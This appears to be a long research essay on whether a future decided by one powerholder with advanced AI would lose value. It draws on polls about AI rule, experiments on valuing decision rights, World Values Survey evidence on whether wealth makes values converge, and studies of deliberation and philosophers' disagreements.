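In late 2025, 41% of likely American voters aged 18 to 39 supported letting an advanced AI system control most public policy decisions, and 49% opposed it (Rasmussen Reports, *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power*). The question began "If AI continues to improve" and asked about a proposal to "take power away from most human lawmakers" (The Washington Times, 2025). In the same poll of 1,496 people, 36% would let AI control individual rights, including those related to speech and religion (The Christian Post).

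The wording may have raised support. It invites people to imagine a better AI than today's and compares it with lawmakers, whom many Americans dislike. It also leaves out who would choose the AI's aims and whether voters could take the power back. The Heartland Institute, a free-market group, sponsored the poll, and the sample included no one over 39.

People are more cautious about AI when a question separates advice from decisions. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that Americans are more open to AI assisting with some high-stakes decisions than to AI making them alone. Someone could therefore support AI advisers throughout government and still vote against the proposal in the Rasmussen poll. In Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026), 78% of Americans surveyed said they had little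 or no say in how companies and the government develop and regulate AI.

### Is having a say valuable in itself?

Suppose a woman wants a say in government, and a sole ruler shares all her other aims and achieves them. If she wanted a say only as protection against bad rule, she has lost nothing, though she still had good reason to oppose him beforehand because she couldn't know how he would rule. But if she values having a say for its own sake, she still lacks something she wants.

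Opinion polls give some evidence that people want protection and good results more than a say. Among Americans who thought public health officials had handled COVID-19 well, 59% approved of rule by experts, compared with 35% of those who thought officials had handled it badly. In *Stealth Democracy* (2002), the political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse argued that most Americans don't want to take part in politics, but want to be able to step in if politicians start serving themselves.

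Experiments can separate the two motives better because researchers can hold the results constant. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux did this with students in France and Japan in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2020). A lead player could choose a risky project and decide how much effort to put into it, or let a partner do both. She stated the minimum effort she would require from the partner to hand over the decision. At that level, keeping control and giving it up should be equally attractive to her.

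The researchers then turned both options into lotteries with the same chances and payoffs, without telling her where the lotteries came from. They asked for the smallest certain payment she would accept in place of each. If she cared only about the payoffs, the two lotteries should be worth the same to her. But the lottery based on giving up control was worth 13 to 25% more on average, which means players had demanded extra money to give up the decision. This was true of 89% of the 274 lead players. Earlier experiments in Switzerland had found a similar effect.

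To find out why, Ferreira and his colleagues replaced the partner with a computer program in some sessions. The players still valued control, even though there was no other person to control or be controlled by. French players valued it slightly less than with a human partner, and Japanese players about twice as much. The only significant motive was the wish to carry out one's own decision. Players paid nothing extra for power over another person or for independence from one. However, a 2017 experiment by Claudia Neri and Hendrik Rommeswinkel, with a different design, found that people valued independence from others.

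A sole ruler could satisfy people's wish to carry out their own decisions by letting them run their own lives. Democracy does less to satisfy that wish, since one vote among millions almost never determines a law. These experiments are therefore better evidence that people would dislike a ruler who managed their lives than that they would miss elections. The stakes were also small, with the average premium worth about one euro at most.

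In a 1990 experiment on fair procedure by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, students worked towards a goal that somebody else set. Some could give their opinion before the goal was fixed, some only afterwards, and others not at all. Students who spoke afterwards thought the procedure was fairer than those who never spoke, even though they couldn't change anything. Those who spoke beforehand thought it was fairer still. A ruler might give people part of what they want just by listening, though they might stop valuing the chance to speak once they realised that he never changed his mind.

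Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer (2000) looked for the same effect in Switzerland, where some cantons let citizens vote on many more issues than others. Residents were happier in cantons with more direct democracy, though the difference was smaller for foreigners, who live under the same laws but can't vote. This suggests that both voting itself and the resulting laws made citizens happier. But David Dorn and colleagues (2008) found no robust link between direct democracy and happiness in newer Swiss data.

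### How much a kind ruler would take away

If people valued a say in the future in the same proportion as players valued control, a future decided by one actor would capture only about 80 to 90% of the attainable value, even if it matched all their other aims. This range is only illustrative, because nobody knows whether a premium measured with small payments applies to government.

How much is lost when people have no say also depends on how having a say combines with other goods. Someone with linear values might count it as a single good, worth as much as one well-used galaxy. With 20 billion galaxies at stake, losing it would matter very little to her. But if she thinks every life is worth a fifth less when the person living it has no say, the loss grows with the population, and the future can never reach more than 80% of its possible value, however many galaxies the ruler fills with happy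 people.

A ruler's kindness would make little difference to some people. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave whose master never interferes is still not free, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. On this view, people in a one-actor future would lack freedom even if the ruler let them do everything they wanted. The ruler could restore their freedom only by giving up the power to overrule them, and would then no longer be the sole decider.

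This weakens Herd's case slightly if people want only to run their own lives, and seriously if many share Pettit's ideal. It also gives people a reason to want more decision-makers than Forethought's model implies are needed. In that model, a million powerholders would achieve nearly everything that eight billion would, but only one person in 8,000 would have a say.

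## Would abundance make values converge?

People would lose less by having no say in the future if everyone came to want much the same things. Herd expects safety and abundance to make values converge in this way. Nobody can test this on a civilisation with the resources of many galaxies, but many countries have gone from poverty to comfort within living memory, and researchers have recorded what their people valued during that change.

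### From survival to self-expression

The best-known account is a version of *modernization theory* that Ronald Inglehart, the founder of the World Values Survey, developed with the political scientist Christian Welzel. Inglehart bases it on two hypotheses in *Postmaterialist Values and the Shift from Survival to Self-Expression Values* (2007). The *scarcity hypothesis* is that people give priority to whatever they need most urgently. Nearly everyone likes freedom, but people who are hungry or in danger put food and safety first. Inglehart calls these priorities materialist. People who can take survival for granted care more about belonging, esteem and self-expression, which he calls postmaterialist priorities. The *socialization hypothesis* is that people form their basic values before adulthood and change them little afterwards. A country's values therefore lag behind its economy and change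 mainly as younger generations replace older ones.

In *Changing Mass Priorities*, Inglehart and Welzel (2010) describe two stages in how values change. Industrialisation moves people from traditional values (such as religion, obedience and national pride) towards secular-rational ones. Later, as knowledge work replaces factory work, people move from survival values (order, economic security and conformity) towards self-expression values, because they feel more secure and their jobs require them to use their own judgment. The Inglehart–Welzel cultural map plots each country on these two scales by its people's average answers. In the surveys from 2005 to 2007, all the high-income countries scored high on both scales, and all the low- and lower-middle-income countries scored low on both.

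In 1970, researchers asked people in six Western European countries to choose between materialist goals, such as fighting rising prices, and postmaterialist goals, such as protecting free speech. Among people aged 65 or over, materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by more than 12 to 1. Among those aged 18 to 25, postmaterialists were slightly ahead. Critics thought the young would become materialists as they aged. *Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006* (Inglehart, 2008) followed groups of people born in the same years over 35 years and found that they didn't. They became more materialist when inflation rose, but only temporarily. Materialists had once outnumbered postmaterialists four to one in these countries, but by 2006 postmaterialists were slightly ahead. In poor countries with little economic growth, young and old gave similar answers, so age alone doesn't explain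 the difference.

This theory doesn't predict that all countries will end up with the same values. *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values* (Inglehart and Baker, 2000) found that economic development was associated with large shifts in values, but that a Protestant, Confucian or Communist past still influenced a country's values. Inglehart expected countries' values to move in the same direction without necessarily converging.

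Inglehart and Welzel also say that differences between nations are much larger than those within them. Most nationalities are at least one or two standard deviations from the Italians on the map, which implies overlaps of only about 62% or 32%. On most individual questions, people from different countries overlap far more. Both findings can be right, because researchers derived the axes from national averages, which favours questions on which countries differ, and because combining many answers cancels out some of the variation among individuals. The map is therefore a better guide to how countries move than to how much a random foreigner would disagree with you.

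### Forty years of divergence

*Worldwide divergence of values* (Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev, 2024) tested for convergence directly. It analysed the answers that 406,185 people in 76 national cultures gave to the World Values Survey between 1981 and 2022, using the 40 questions about values that appeared in all seven rounds. Jackson and Medvedev converted each question to a scale from 0 to 1, averaged the answers in each country, and calculated the standard deviation of these averages in each round. This spread tended to grow for 27 of the 40 questions, whereas convergence would have reduced it. Countries also moved further from the world median on average. *Is modernization widening cultural differences?* (Talhelm, 2026) puts the overall increase in spread at 28%.

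Answers diverged most on whether homosexuality, euthanasia, divorce, prostitution, suicide and abortion are justifiable, and on whether children should learn obedience. The spread of answers grew by 141% on homosexuality, 94% on prostitution, 61% on euthanasia and 42% on obedience. All seven questions are closely related to *emancipative values*, Welzel's measure of how far people put individual freedom before obedience to the group. On average, people in Europe, the Americas and Oceania became more permissive on these questions, while answers in Asia and Africa hardly changed. The main division is between high-income Western countries and the rest of the world.

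Some countries moved in opposite directions. Between the first and latest surveys, the share of Australians who named obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39% to 18%. In Pakistan, it rose from 32% to 49%.

Countries with similar incomes held similar values throughout the period, but geographic closeness became a better predictor of similarity. Its standardised effect rose from 0.16 to 0.35 as neighbouring countries became more alike and the world's regions grew apart.

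The more countries differ in their values, the more a decider's nationality matters. In Pew's 2025 survey, differences between countries accounted for 33% of the variation in views on homosexuality, and two people from different countries differed 22% more than two from the same country. If the spread of national averages used to be smaller by the factor Jackson and Medvedev report, and people within each country disagreed as much as they do now, those figures would have been about 8% and 4%.

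That calculation probably exaggerates the change, because the list of countries also changed. Some of Jackson and Medvedev's comparisons include only 11 countries from the first round but 52 from the latest. To check whether this explained the result, they repeated the analysis with the 18 countries that took part in at least five rounds, and with 33 countries that had data for the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. Values diverged in both groups, but the 33 countries were no further apart in the 2010s than in the 2000s.

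Other critics doubt that people in different countries understand the questions in the same way. José Alemán and Dwayne Woods (2016) concluded that scores on Inglehart's and Welzel's indexes were comparable only among a small number of rich democracies. Inglehart and Welzel had argued that national averages on these indexes are as stable as GDP per person and closely track democracy and gender equality, which would be unlikely if the indexes measured nothing real. But an index can predict democracy well and still misstate how far apart two countries' values are. Jackson and Medvedev analyse single questions and track changes over time, so this problem affects their main results less. Even if Pakistanis understand a question differently from people elsewhere, researchers can still see whether Pakistanis' answers have changed.

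### The same path at different speeds

Growing differences don't necessarily contradict modernization theory. *Cultural Change, Slow and Fast* estimates that 40 to 50 years passed between Western countries becoming secure after the Second World War and changes such as the legalisation of same-sex marriage. Inglehart's *Cultural Evolution* describes how attitudes to gender equality and homosexuality changed slowly at first, as younger generations replaced older ones. Once the new views seemed dominant, pressure to conform began to favour them, and attitudes changed faster.

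Suppose approval of divorce follows the same S-shaped curve in two countries, but one country is 30 years behind the other. The table uses invented figures.

| Year | Leading country | Following country | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0% | 2 |
| 20 | 12% | 1% | 11 |
| 40 | 50% | 5% | 45 |
| 55 | 82% | 18% | 64 |
| 70 | 95% | 50% | 45 |
| 90 | 99% | 88% | 11 |

A researcher whose data ended in year 55 would report strong divergence, even though the countries will eventually agree. But if approval in the following country stayed at 18% from then on, the first 55 years of data would look the same, and the gap would eventually grow to about 82 points.

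Researchers can tell a delay from a lasting difference by comparing countries when they have been equally rich for equally long, rather than in the same year. They can also check whether young people in the lagging country are moving towards the leading country's views, and whether the gap narrows once nearly everyone in the leading country holds those views.

### Rich countries outside the West

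Hong Kong and Canada both had a GDP of about $25,000 per person in 2000 and about $50,000 in 2020. On the scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. Jackson and Medvedev point out that the gap grew by half. But Hong Kong's score in 2020 was only a little below Canada's in 2000, and if it kept rising at the same pace, it would reach Canada's 2020 score around 2060. So far, the figures are as consistent with Hong Kong following Canada after a delay as with a lasting difference between them.

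Jackson and Medvedev, and later Talhelm, also compare the share of people in Hong Kong and Canada who think children should learn responsibility. This share rose from 19% to 52% in Hong Kong and fell from 53% to 47% in Canada. They use the example to show that growing wealth can affect cultures differently. But the two places converged on this question, since the gap between them shrank from 34 points to 5.

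Japan has been rich for longer, and its people have changed some views much faster than others. *General perception of the diversification of child-rearing environments in Japan* reports that 88% of respondents in 1992 thought married couples should have children. By 2021, 55% of men and 37% of women agreed. The share who thought being a housewife was as fulfilling as paid work fell less, from just over 70% in the 1990s to about 65%. In Pew's 2025 survey, a smaller share of Japanese than Americans called homosexuality unacceptable, so the most permissive rich countries aren't all Western.

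The oil states of the Gulf fit the theory less well, since wealth hasn't made them secular. Inglehart argues that countries such as Kuwait have unequal incomes and ineffective governments, so many people there didn't grow up feeling secure. Jackson and Medvedev suggest that countries such as Qatar may not have been rich for long enough, or that Islam has become part of a national identity that distinguishes them from the West. The first two explanations could account for almost any exception to the theory, unless researchers specify in advance how much security is needed and for how long.

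Talhelm offers evidence from within China that economic growth can widen differences. Growing rice required farmers to share irrigation and labour, and he thinks this made rice regions more collectivist than wheat regions. He measured collectivism with an index of census figures, such as how many people live alone. The index's correlation with rice farming rose from 0.18 in 1982 to 0.38 in 2020, even though the rice provinces' economies had grown slightly faster. But China has only about 30 provinces, so this is weak evidence that the link became stronger.

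Which countries converge may also depend on politics. In *Clashing Values*, Akaliyski and Welzel (2020) found that Europeans' values diverged along a new geopolitical boundary after communism ended. Talhelm cites related evidence that values converged among European Union countries while the differences between the Union and its neighbours grew. If two rival blocs develop advanced AI, growing wealth might therefore make values more similar within each bloc but not between them.

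The newest data can't settle the question yet. For the seven most divergent questions, the spread between countries levelled off after the mid-2000s survey round. This could mean that the countries behind are starting to catch up, or just that the countries ahead have slowed down. More results from the eighth round of the World Values Survey should help when they come out. The recent rise in Greek support for a strong leader doesn't fit well with a steady move towards self-expression, but it is only one question in one country.

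In *World Value Drift*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson calls it mildly good news that the rest of the world isn't following the West. He thinks humanity has too little cultural variety and that selection among cultures is now weak. But he suspects that elites everywhere are closer to rich Westerners, and that everyone else will eventually follow the elites. If he is right about elites, likely deciders from different countries would resemble each other more than their publics do.

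Hanson's post gives no data on elites, and the evidence on educated people is mixed. Jackson and Medvedev cite a study in which more educated people were culturally closer to Americans. But on Inglehart and Welzel's map, highly educated Chinese remain far from highly educated Japanese, and even further from most other nationalities.

### Beyond today's rich countries

No survey covers people thousands of times richer than today's Swedes. The scarcity hypothesis explains why people's priorities change when they stop worrying about survival, but it gives little basis for predicting their priorities after centuries without that worry. In Western Europe, the shift to postmaterialism had slowed by 2006, and the youngest adults were no more postmaterialist than those born just after the Second World War. Inglehart attributes this to stagnant incomes, youth unemployment and welfare cuts. Another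 possibility is that extra wealth has little effect on values once people feel safe.

Abundance might also remove some of the reasons people come to value autonomy. Inglehart and Welzel think one reason is that modern employers need educated workers who think for themselves. Governments find it costly to repress such workers, which helps democracy. If machines did all the work, people might no longer need much education, and a ruler could repress them without making himself poorer. They would be a little like citizens who live on oil revenue. However rich people were, they might also feel insecure if one man could take everything away.

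Security might also let people become more different. Talhelm thinks modernization helps people grow in directions they already favoured, as water helps a seed grow. He cites the historian Fernand Braudel, who thought poverty had forced medieval civilisations to resemble each other. In data from 76 countries, the richer the country, the more men and women tended to differ in traits such as patience, altruism and willingness to take risks (r = 0.67). This might partly reflect better measurement in rich countries, where people may be more used to answering such questions.

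Jackson and Medvedev found no general trend in disagreement within countries as they got richer. Disagreement grew in some countries and shrank in others, and Swedes and Norwegians came to largely agree that divorce and abortion are justifiable. If wealth freed individuals to develop different values, disagreement should generally grow. *Disentangling the Three Facets of Mass Ideological Polarization* describes a theory that predicts this growth because people in developed societies have more varied jobs, information and ways of life.

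But people can agree on what to permit and still want very different things for themselves. A worldwide move towards self-expression values would therefore do little to answer MacAskill's worry that ideals differ in their details. It would still help, because fewer people would object to how others live. A ruler with such values would be more likely to leave others some galaxies, as Herd hopes, and owners would have fewer moral objections to the trades that Forethought's case depends on. The evidence so far suggests that wealth encourages this tolerance in many countries, but not that it will do so everywhere.

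Very long lives could slow any convergence. Values have changed largely because younger generations have replaced older ones. If people lived for 800 years instead of 80, and had children correspondingly later, a change that once took 40 years might take 400.

### A ruler who decides early

Even if the values of people everywhere eventually converged, that wouldn't determine the values of one actor who decides early. Someone who gained sole control of advanced AI in the next ten years would probably already be an adult, with values formed in today's world. That person could decide how to use the galaxies decades before a generation raised in abundance was old enough to object.

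If the socialization hypothesis is right, he would also change little afterwards, which is evidence against Herd's hope that centuries of safety would improve him. But the evidence for the hypothesis comes mostly from averages, which can stay level while individuals move in opposite directions. Whole generations also sometimes change their minds as adults. Nobutaka Ike (1973) found that 52% of Japanese people in their early fifties in 1953 were willing to leave everything to political leaders. Fifteen years later, only 39% of the same generation were.

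Attitudes toward homosexuality in rich countries have recently changed faster than generations replace each other, so many adults must also have changed their minds. Pressure to conform seems to have sped up this change, but it would hardly affect a ruler with secure power.

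## Do surveys show what people would value on reflection?

Surveys record what people say today, often within seconds of hearing a question. A ruler with centuries to think might end up with quite different values, and so might the people who judge the future he creates. Some psychologists doubt that survey answers even show what people value now.

### Answers made up on the spot

In a 1971 experiment by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, students chose between pairs of bets that were worth about the same on average. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4, and the riskier one a one-in-three chance of winning $16. The students later said what price they would sell each bet for. Of the 173 students, 127 put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one. They seem to have worked out a preference each time someone asked, paying more attention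 to the odds when choosing and to the prize when setting a price.

In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller argued that most people have no fixed opinion to report when asked a political question, so they rely on whatever comes to mind. That may depend on recent news or the previous question.

Moral opinions can be just as loosely held. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a Swedish park to rate moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). A hidden slip of paper then reversed the meaning of two statements but left the ratings in place, so someone who had agreed that morality should be similar in all cultures now appeared to have agreed that it should vary. When participants read the statements aloud and explained their ratings, 69% accepted at least one reversal,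 and they often argued clearly for the view they had just rejected. People who said they had strong moral opinions were no better at noticing. Those who gave extreme ratings were better, but about a third of the reversals went unnoticed even at the ends of the scale. According to Lund University's *The Choice Blindness Lab*, false feedback about past choices can also change what people prefer later. An adviser might therefore change a ruler's views by misreporting his earlier ones to him.

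Unstable answers make surveys understate the share of variation that comes from differences between countries. Random errors make compatriots look more different than they are, but mostly cancel out in a national average. Suppose differences between countries account for 14% of the variation in answers, as they did for care, and 40% of the variation within countries is random error. Without that error, differences between countries would account for 21% of the variation, and two people from different countries would typically differ 13% more than two compatriots, instead of 8% more.

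Other errors hide differences between countries. Experts agree that East Asians are more collectivist than North Americans, but Steven Heine and colleagues (2002) found no such difference in ordinary questionnaires, apparently because people compare themselves with those around them. The expected difference became clearer when the researchers told participants whom to compare themselves with.

Gary King and colleagues (2004) found that people in China rated their say in government more highly than people in Mexico did, although Mexicans had recently voted out their ruling party and China has no competitive national elections. The researchers also asked both groups to rate invented characters with more or less political influence. When they compared people's ratings of themselves with their ratings of these characters, the Chinese had less say than the Mexicans.

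A phrase can also mean different things in different places. The World Values Survey asks whether "most people" can be trusted, and Jan Delhey, Kenneth Newton and Christian Welzel (2011) found that people in countries with a Confucian heritage seem to take this to mean a narrower group than people elsewhere do. Differences in how people use rating scales may matter less than critics fear. Chuansheng Chen and colleagues (1995) found that Japanese and Taiwanese students chose the middle of a scale more often than North Americans did, but the effect was too small to change the comparisons between countries.

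### Can researchers compare national scores?

Researchers often combine several questions into an index. The index has *measurement invariance* if people with the same attitude give the same answers wherever they live. This requires that the questions belong together in every country, that a stronger attitude raises the answers by the same amount everywhere, and that people start from the same point on the scale. If people in one country always start higher, the index can still show whether their attitude has strengthened, but it will overstate that attitude relative to other countries.

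Many well-known measures fail this test. *Measurement Invariance*, a textbook chapter, lists several examples, including the World Values Survey's questions about democracy and gender roles and the European Social Survey's measure of Schwartz's values. Alemán and Woods found the same problem in Inglehart's and Welzel's indexes, and their finding started a long dispute.

Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023), in *Non-invariance?*, argue that many failures result from arithmetic, not from differences in how people understand the questions. For example, suppose half the people in one country accept abortion and the same half accept divorce, so the two answers correlate perfectly. In another country, half accept abortion but 95% accept divorce. Even if everyone there who accepts abortion also accepts divorce, the correlation is only 0.23. A standard test would suggest that the questions belong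 together in the first country but barely do in the second, even though people in both might understand them the same way.

*Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (2022) replies that several of Welzel's main arguments are conceptually and statistically incorrect. The two sides disagree partly about what an index is. The critics treat survey answers as effects of an underlying attitude, so the answers should rise and fall together. Welzel treats an index more like a cost-of-living index, which can combine rent and bread even if their prices move independently. The critics say he hasn't justified this. In a response that Rudnev (2016) published as *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, Welzel again defends his indexes by pointing to their links with the outcomes they should predict.

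The arithmetic shows that a test can fail even when people understood the questions, but their scores may still not be comparable. Sokolov found that Welzel's index of emancipative values as a whole isn't comparable across countries, but that the part about personal choice probably is. That part covers homosexuality, abortion and divorce, so the large differences between countries on these issues, which have grown over time, are probably real.

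### Evidence that the answers mean something

Averaging the answers to several questions removes much of the noise. Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder (2008) found that Americans' political views look unstable when researchers use one question at a time, but quite stable over several years when they combine many questions on the same topic. Taciano Milfont and colleagues (2016) followed almost 4,000 New Zealanders for three years. Those who gave a group of Schwartz's values more weight than other people did at the start usually still did at the end.

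Survey answers can also predict real decisions. Some Swiss towns used to vote by secret ballot on whether individual immigrants should become citizens. Jens Hainmueller and colleagues (2015) later asked Swiss people to choose between invented applicants. In the most accurate version of the survey, details such as an applicant's country of origin affected the answers about as much as they had affected the real votes, to within two percentage points on average.

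Anat Bardi and Shalom Schwartz (2003) compared people's values with their behaviour, as reported by themselves, their partners or their peers. People who valued tradition or excitement tended to live accordingly, but people who valued benevolence were only slightly more helpful than others. Bardi and Schwartz suggest that social pressure makes people help others even when they don't especially value benevolence. A ruler wouldn't feel that pressure, so his values might predict his behaviour better than an ordinary person's values predict theirs.

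German students' answers to the Global Preference Survey's questions matched the choices they made with real money in economic games. This agreement is less reassuring because Matteo Galizzi and Daniel Navarro-Martinez (2019) found that such games poorly predict how people treat others outside the laboratory.

### A weekend of discussion

Even stable and honest answers may change when people learn more. In a *deliberative poll*, a random sample of citizens answers a questionnaire, reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts, and then answers the same questionnaire again. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports on 526 American voters who spent a long weekend in Dallas in 2019 discussing 47 policy proposals. A control group of 844 answered the questions without taking part, and their views hardly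 changed.

Democrats and Republicans had been sharply divided on 26 of the proposals. Stanford News (2021) reports that the parties moved closer on 22 of these, and significantly so on 19. The table shows average support, on a scale from 0 to 10, for five of the proposals before and after the weekend. Fishkin and colleagues calculated the gaps before rounding.

| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
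|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.3 → 2.4 | 7.1 → 4.7 | 3.8 → 2.3 |
| Keep protecting migrants who arrived illegally as children | 8.7 → 9.3 | 4.6 → 6.1 | 4.1 → 3.1 |
| Use taxes or market incentives to cut emissions | 8.0 → 8.2 | 4.2 → 5.2 | 3.8 → 3.0 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.9 | 3.5 → 3.0 | 4.6 → 5.0 |
| Expand oil and gas production | 3.9 → 3.2 | 7.0 → 6.5 | 3.1 → 3.3 |

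On the two immigration proposals in the table, both parties became more welcoming, and the gap narrowed because Republicans moved further. This fits Herd's expectation that reflection moves different people in the same direction. But Stanford News reports that attitudes shifted as participants learned how a policy would affect others in the room, and a ruler might never meet the people his decisions affect. The last two gaps in the table grew slightly, though not significantly.

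The change in participants' views may not have lasted. PolicyEd (2022) says they eventually returned to their old views, but Persuasion's *Deliberation Can Save Democracy* says that a year later they voted in line with the views they held after the discussions.

Across 21 deliberative polls, most of them in Britain and the United States, participants' answers moved by about a fifth of the scale on average, though some of that movement was probably noise. People within each discussion group did not come much closer together, as the standard deviation of their answers fell by only about a hundredth of the scale. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) also suggests that people adopt well-reasoned arguments selectively, which can rearrange opinions in ways that ordinary measures of polarisation miss.

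Discussion among like-minded people can drive groups further apart. Sunstein (2009) describes French citizens who liked their president and distrusted American intentions on foreign aid, and who felt both more strongly after talking to each other. In an experiment by David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie (2007), people from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs discussed climate change, affirmative action and same-sex unions in separate groups. Members of each group came to agree more, but the two cities moved further apart. The situation of a ruler who reflected only among friends would be more like that of these groups than that of the mixed ones in Dallas.

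### Moral arguments

Deliberative polls mostly concern policy, but some experiments test how people respond to arguments about right and wrong. Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer (2020) assigned students to a class on the ethics of eating meat or one on charitable giving. Afterwards, 43% of the first group called eating factory-farmed meat unethical, compared with 29% of the second. According to campus receipts, the share of purchases containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the first group and didn't change in the second.

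The argument persuaded some students, but it also left the class more divided. At these rates, two students from the meat class would disagree 49% of the time, compared with 41% for two from the other class. Even an argument that eventually convinces everyone will at some point have convinced only half of them, so a short experiment can't show what views people would end up with on reflection.

Many people don't change their minds at all. Matthew Stanley and colleagues (2018) gave participants reasons against a moral decision they had just made, and most participants stuck with their decision.

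### Philosophers after years of thought

Professional philosophers have spent far longer on such questions. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a 2020 survey that 1,785 philosophers completed, 23% of those invited. The table shows the share who accepted or leaned towards each answer. Respondents could choose more than one answer, or none.

| Question | Most popular answer | Main alternatives |
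|---|---|---|
| Would you enter the experience machine? | No: 77% | Yes: 13% |
| What makes a life go well? | An objective list of goods: 53% | Getting what one wants: 19%; good experiences: 13% |
| Which ethical theory is right? | Virtue ethics: 37% | Deontology: 32%; consequentialism: 31% |
| Is it permissible to eat meat? | Yes: 48% | No: 45% |
| Should one push the man off the footbridge? | No: 56% | Yes: 22% |
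| Would you choose immortality? | Yes: 45% | No: 41% |
| Would an uploaded person survive? | No: 54% | Yes: 28% |
| Are there objective moral truths (moral realism)? | Yes: 62% | No: 26% |
| Will some future AI systems be conscious? | Yes: 39% | No: 27% |

Consequentialists judge acts by their results, deontologists by duties and rights, and virtue ethicists by the character they express. Two random philosophers who each endorsed only one of these theories would disagree 66% of the time, compared with 67% if everyone had picked one of the three at random. However, these theories are mainly about how to act, so people who accept different theories may still want similar futures.

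The answers about wellbeing matter more for a one-actor future. Only 13% of philosophers favour the view that only experiences matter, so a philosopher chosen at random probably wouldn't design a universe solely around pleasure. But the 53% who believe in an objective list may disagree about whether things like knowledge, friendship or beauty belong on it, or about how much each matters, so the survey can't show whether two of them would want the same society.

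Agreeing on one question also didn't make philosophers agree on many others. Bourget and Chalmers found that the ten most informative answers together explained only 12% of the variation in the rest. This fits MacAskill's view that people can share a basic outlook and still make many separate choices within it.

Bourget and Chalmers also compared the answers of philosophers who took part in both 2009 and 2020. Most positions gained or lost less than two percentage points, though consequentialism lost four and virtue ethics gained about four. They take the small changes as a sign that philosophers rarely change their minds. But these are net changes, so they would also be small if many people had switched in opposite directions.

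Philosophers are an unrepresentative sample of reflective people. About 80% of the respondents worked in the analytic tradition, more than half worked in the United States, and nearly four in five were men. People may also enter the field because they already hold certain views, and they can advance their careers by disagreeing with colleagues. Philosophers agree much more on some practical questions: 82% call early abortion permissible and 75% reject capital punishment. But this agreement may reflect the politics of universities as much as careful thought.

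Expertise doesn't remove the instability found in ordinary respondents' answers, either. Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2015) found that the wording and order of moral cases affected philosophers' judgments as much as those of other academics, even when the philosophers had time to reconsider or claimed expertise on the cases.

People who spend a weekend deliberating in Dallas get information and critics but very little time. Philosophers can think about a question for a whole career, but they have no superintelligent adviser and can't escape their colleagues' opinions. Neither situation is close to the conditions Herd describes, though philosophers' continued disagreement is some evidence that time and arguments alone don't lead people to agree.

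### Disagreements about facts and about ends

Better information should remove disagreements about facts, but not necessarily disagreements about what is good in itself.

The philosopher Richard Brandt tried to separate differences in values from differences in factual beliefs during his fieldwork among the Hopi of Arizona in the 1940s. Hopi children tied strings to birds and played with them so roughly that the birds often died, and adults didn't object. Brandt looked for a factual belief that would explain this, such as that birds feel no pain, but found none. He concluded that the Hopi cared less about the birds' suffering than he did. But he may have missed a relevant belief, since nobody can check every belief that bears on a moral judgment.

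Larger studies compare how well people's factual beliefs and values predict their views on policy. Victor Fuchs, Alan Krueger and James Poterba (1998) asked economists at leading American universities about their values, the policies they favoured, and their estimates of quantities such as the effect of taxes on work. The economists' policy views depended more on their values than on their estimates. Stefanie Stantcheva (2021) found that ordinary Americans' support for taxes also depended more on their views about fairness and government than on whether they thought taxes harm the economy. These results don't fully separate values from factual beliefs, because someone's idea of fairness may depend on beliefs about why people are poor.

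Correcting people's factual mistakes sometimes does little to change their attitudes. Daniel Hopkins, John Sides and Jack Citrin (2019) told Americans how many immigrants live in the country, which many had overestimated, but this barely changed their attitudes to immigration. In a survey by Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin (2016), 64% of Americans opposed genetically modified food, and about seven in ten of these opponents wanted to prohibit it whatever its risks and benefits. If they are right that learning about the risks and benefits wouldn't change their minds, this information would remove less than a third of the opposition, but they may be wrong.

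The future could still depend heavily on the factual question of which digital minds can feel. If people knew the answer for certain, many disagreements about how to treat these minds might disappear. The philosophers' division over future AI systems may therefore overstate how much they would disagree about what is good if they knew the answer.

### More or less diverse after reflection?

Surveys probably overstate how much people would disagree about many current policies on reflection. Some of the differences they record are random, some depend on false beliefs, and discussion in mixed groups can narrow others. But the studies of taxes and genetically modified food suggest that much of the disagreement would remain even if people were better informed.

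Surveys are more likely to understate than overstate how much reflective people would disagree about the best use of vast resources. Most survey questions concern ordinary life, where people with different ideals often agree, and use broad words that hide how those ideals differ. Many people have also never considered what makes a life good when anything is possible, and philosophers who have considered it still disagree. This weakens Herd's case more than Habryka's, since Habryka's doesn't require people to agree closely.

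Researchers could test this by paying several thousand people from many countries to spend a year studying moral questions, with full access to facts and the best arguments on all sides. Before and after the year, participants would say how they would divide distant galaxies among several kinds of society and how bad they would find each alternative. A control group would answer the same questions without the year of study.

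The researchers would need to ask each question twice, perhaps a month apart, to separate real differences from noise. Suppose that before the year begins, the variance of people's answers is 1 and the two sets of answers correlate at 0.6. Real differences account for 0.6 of that variance. If the total variance falls to 0.8 afterwards but the correlation rises to 0.9, real differences account for 0.72. Real disagreement would have grown by 20%, even though the variance of the answers had fallen by 20%. The slight narrowing of opinion in deliberative polls could hide a change of this kind.

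The researchers should also present the arguments in a random order, to test whether the order affects people's conclusions. Even a clear result after one year would not show whether people's values would change direction over centuries.
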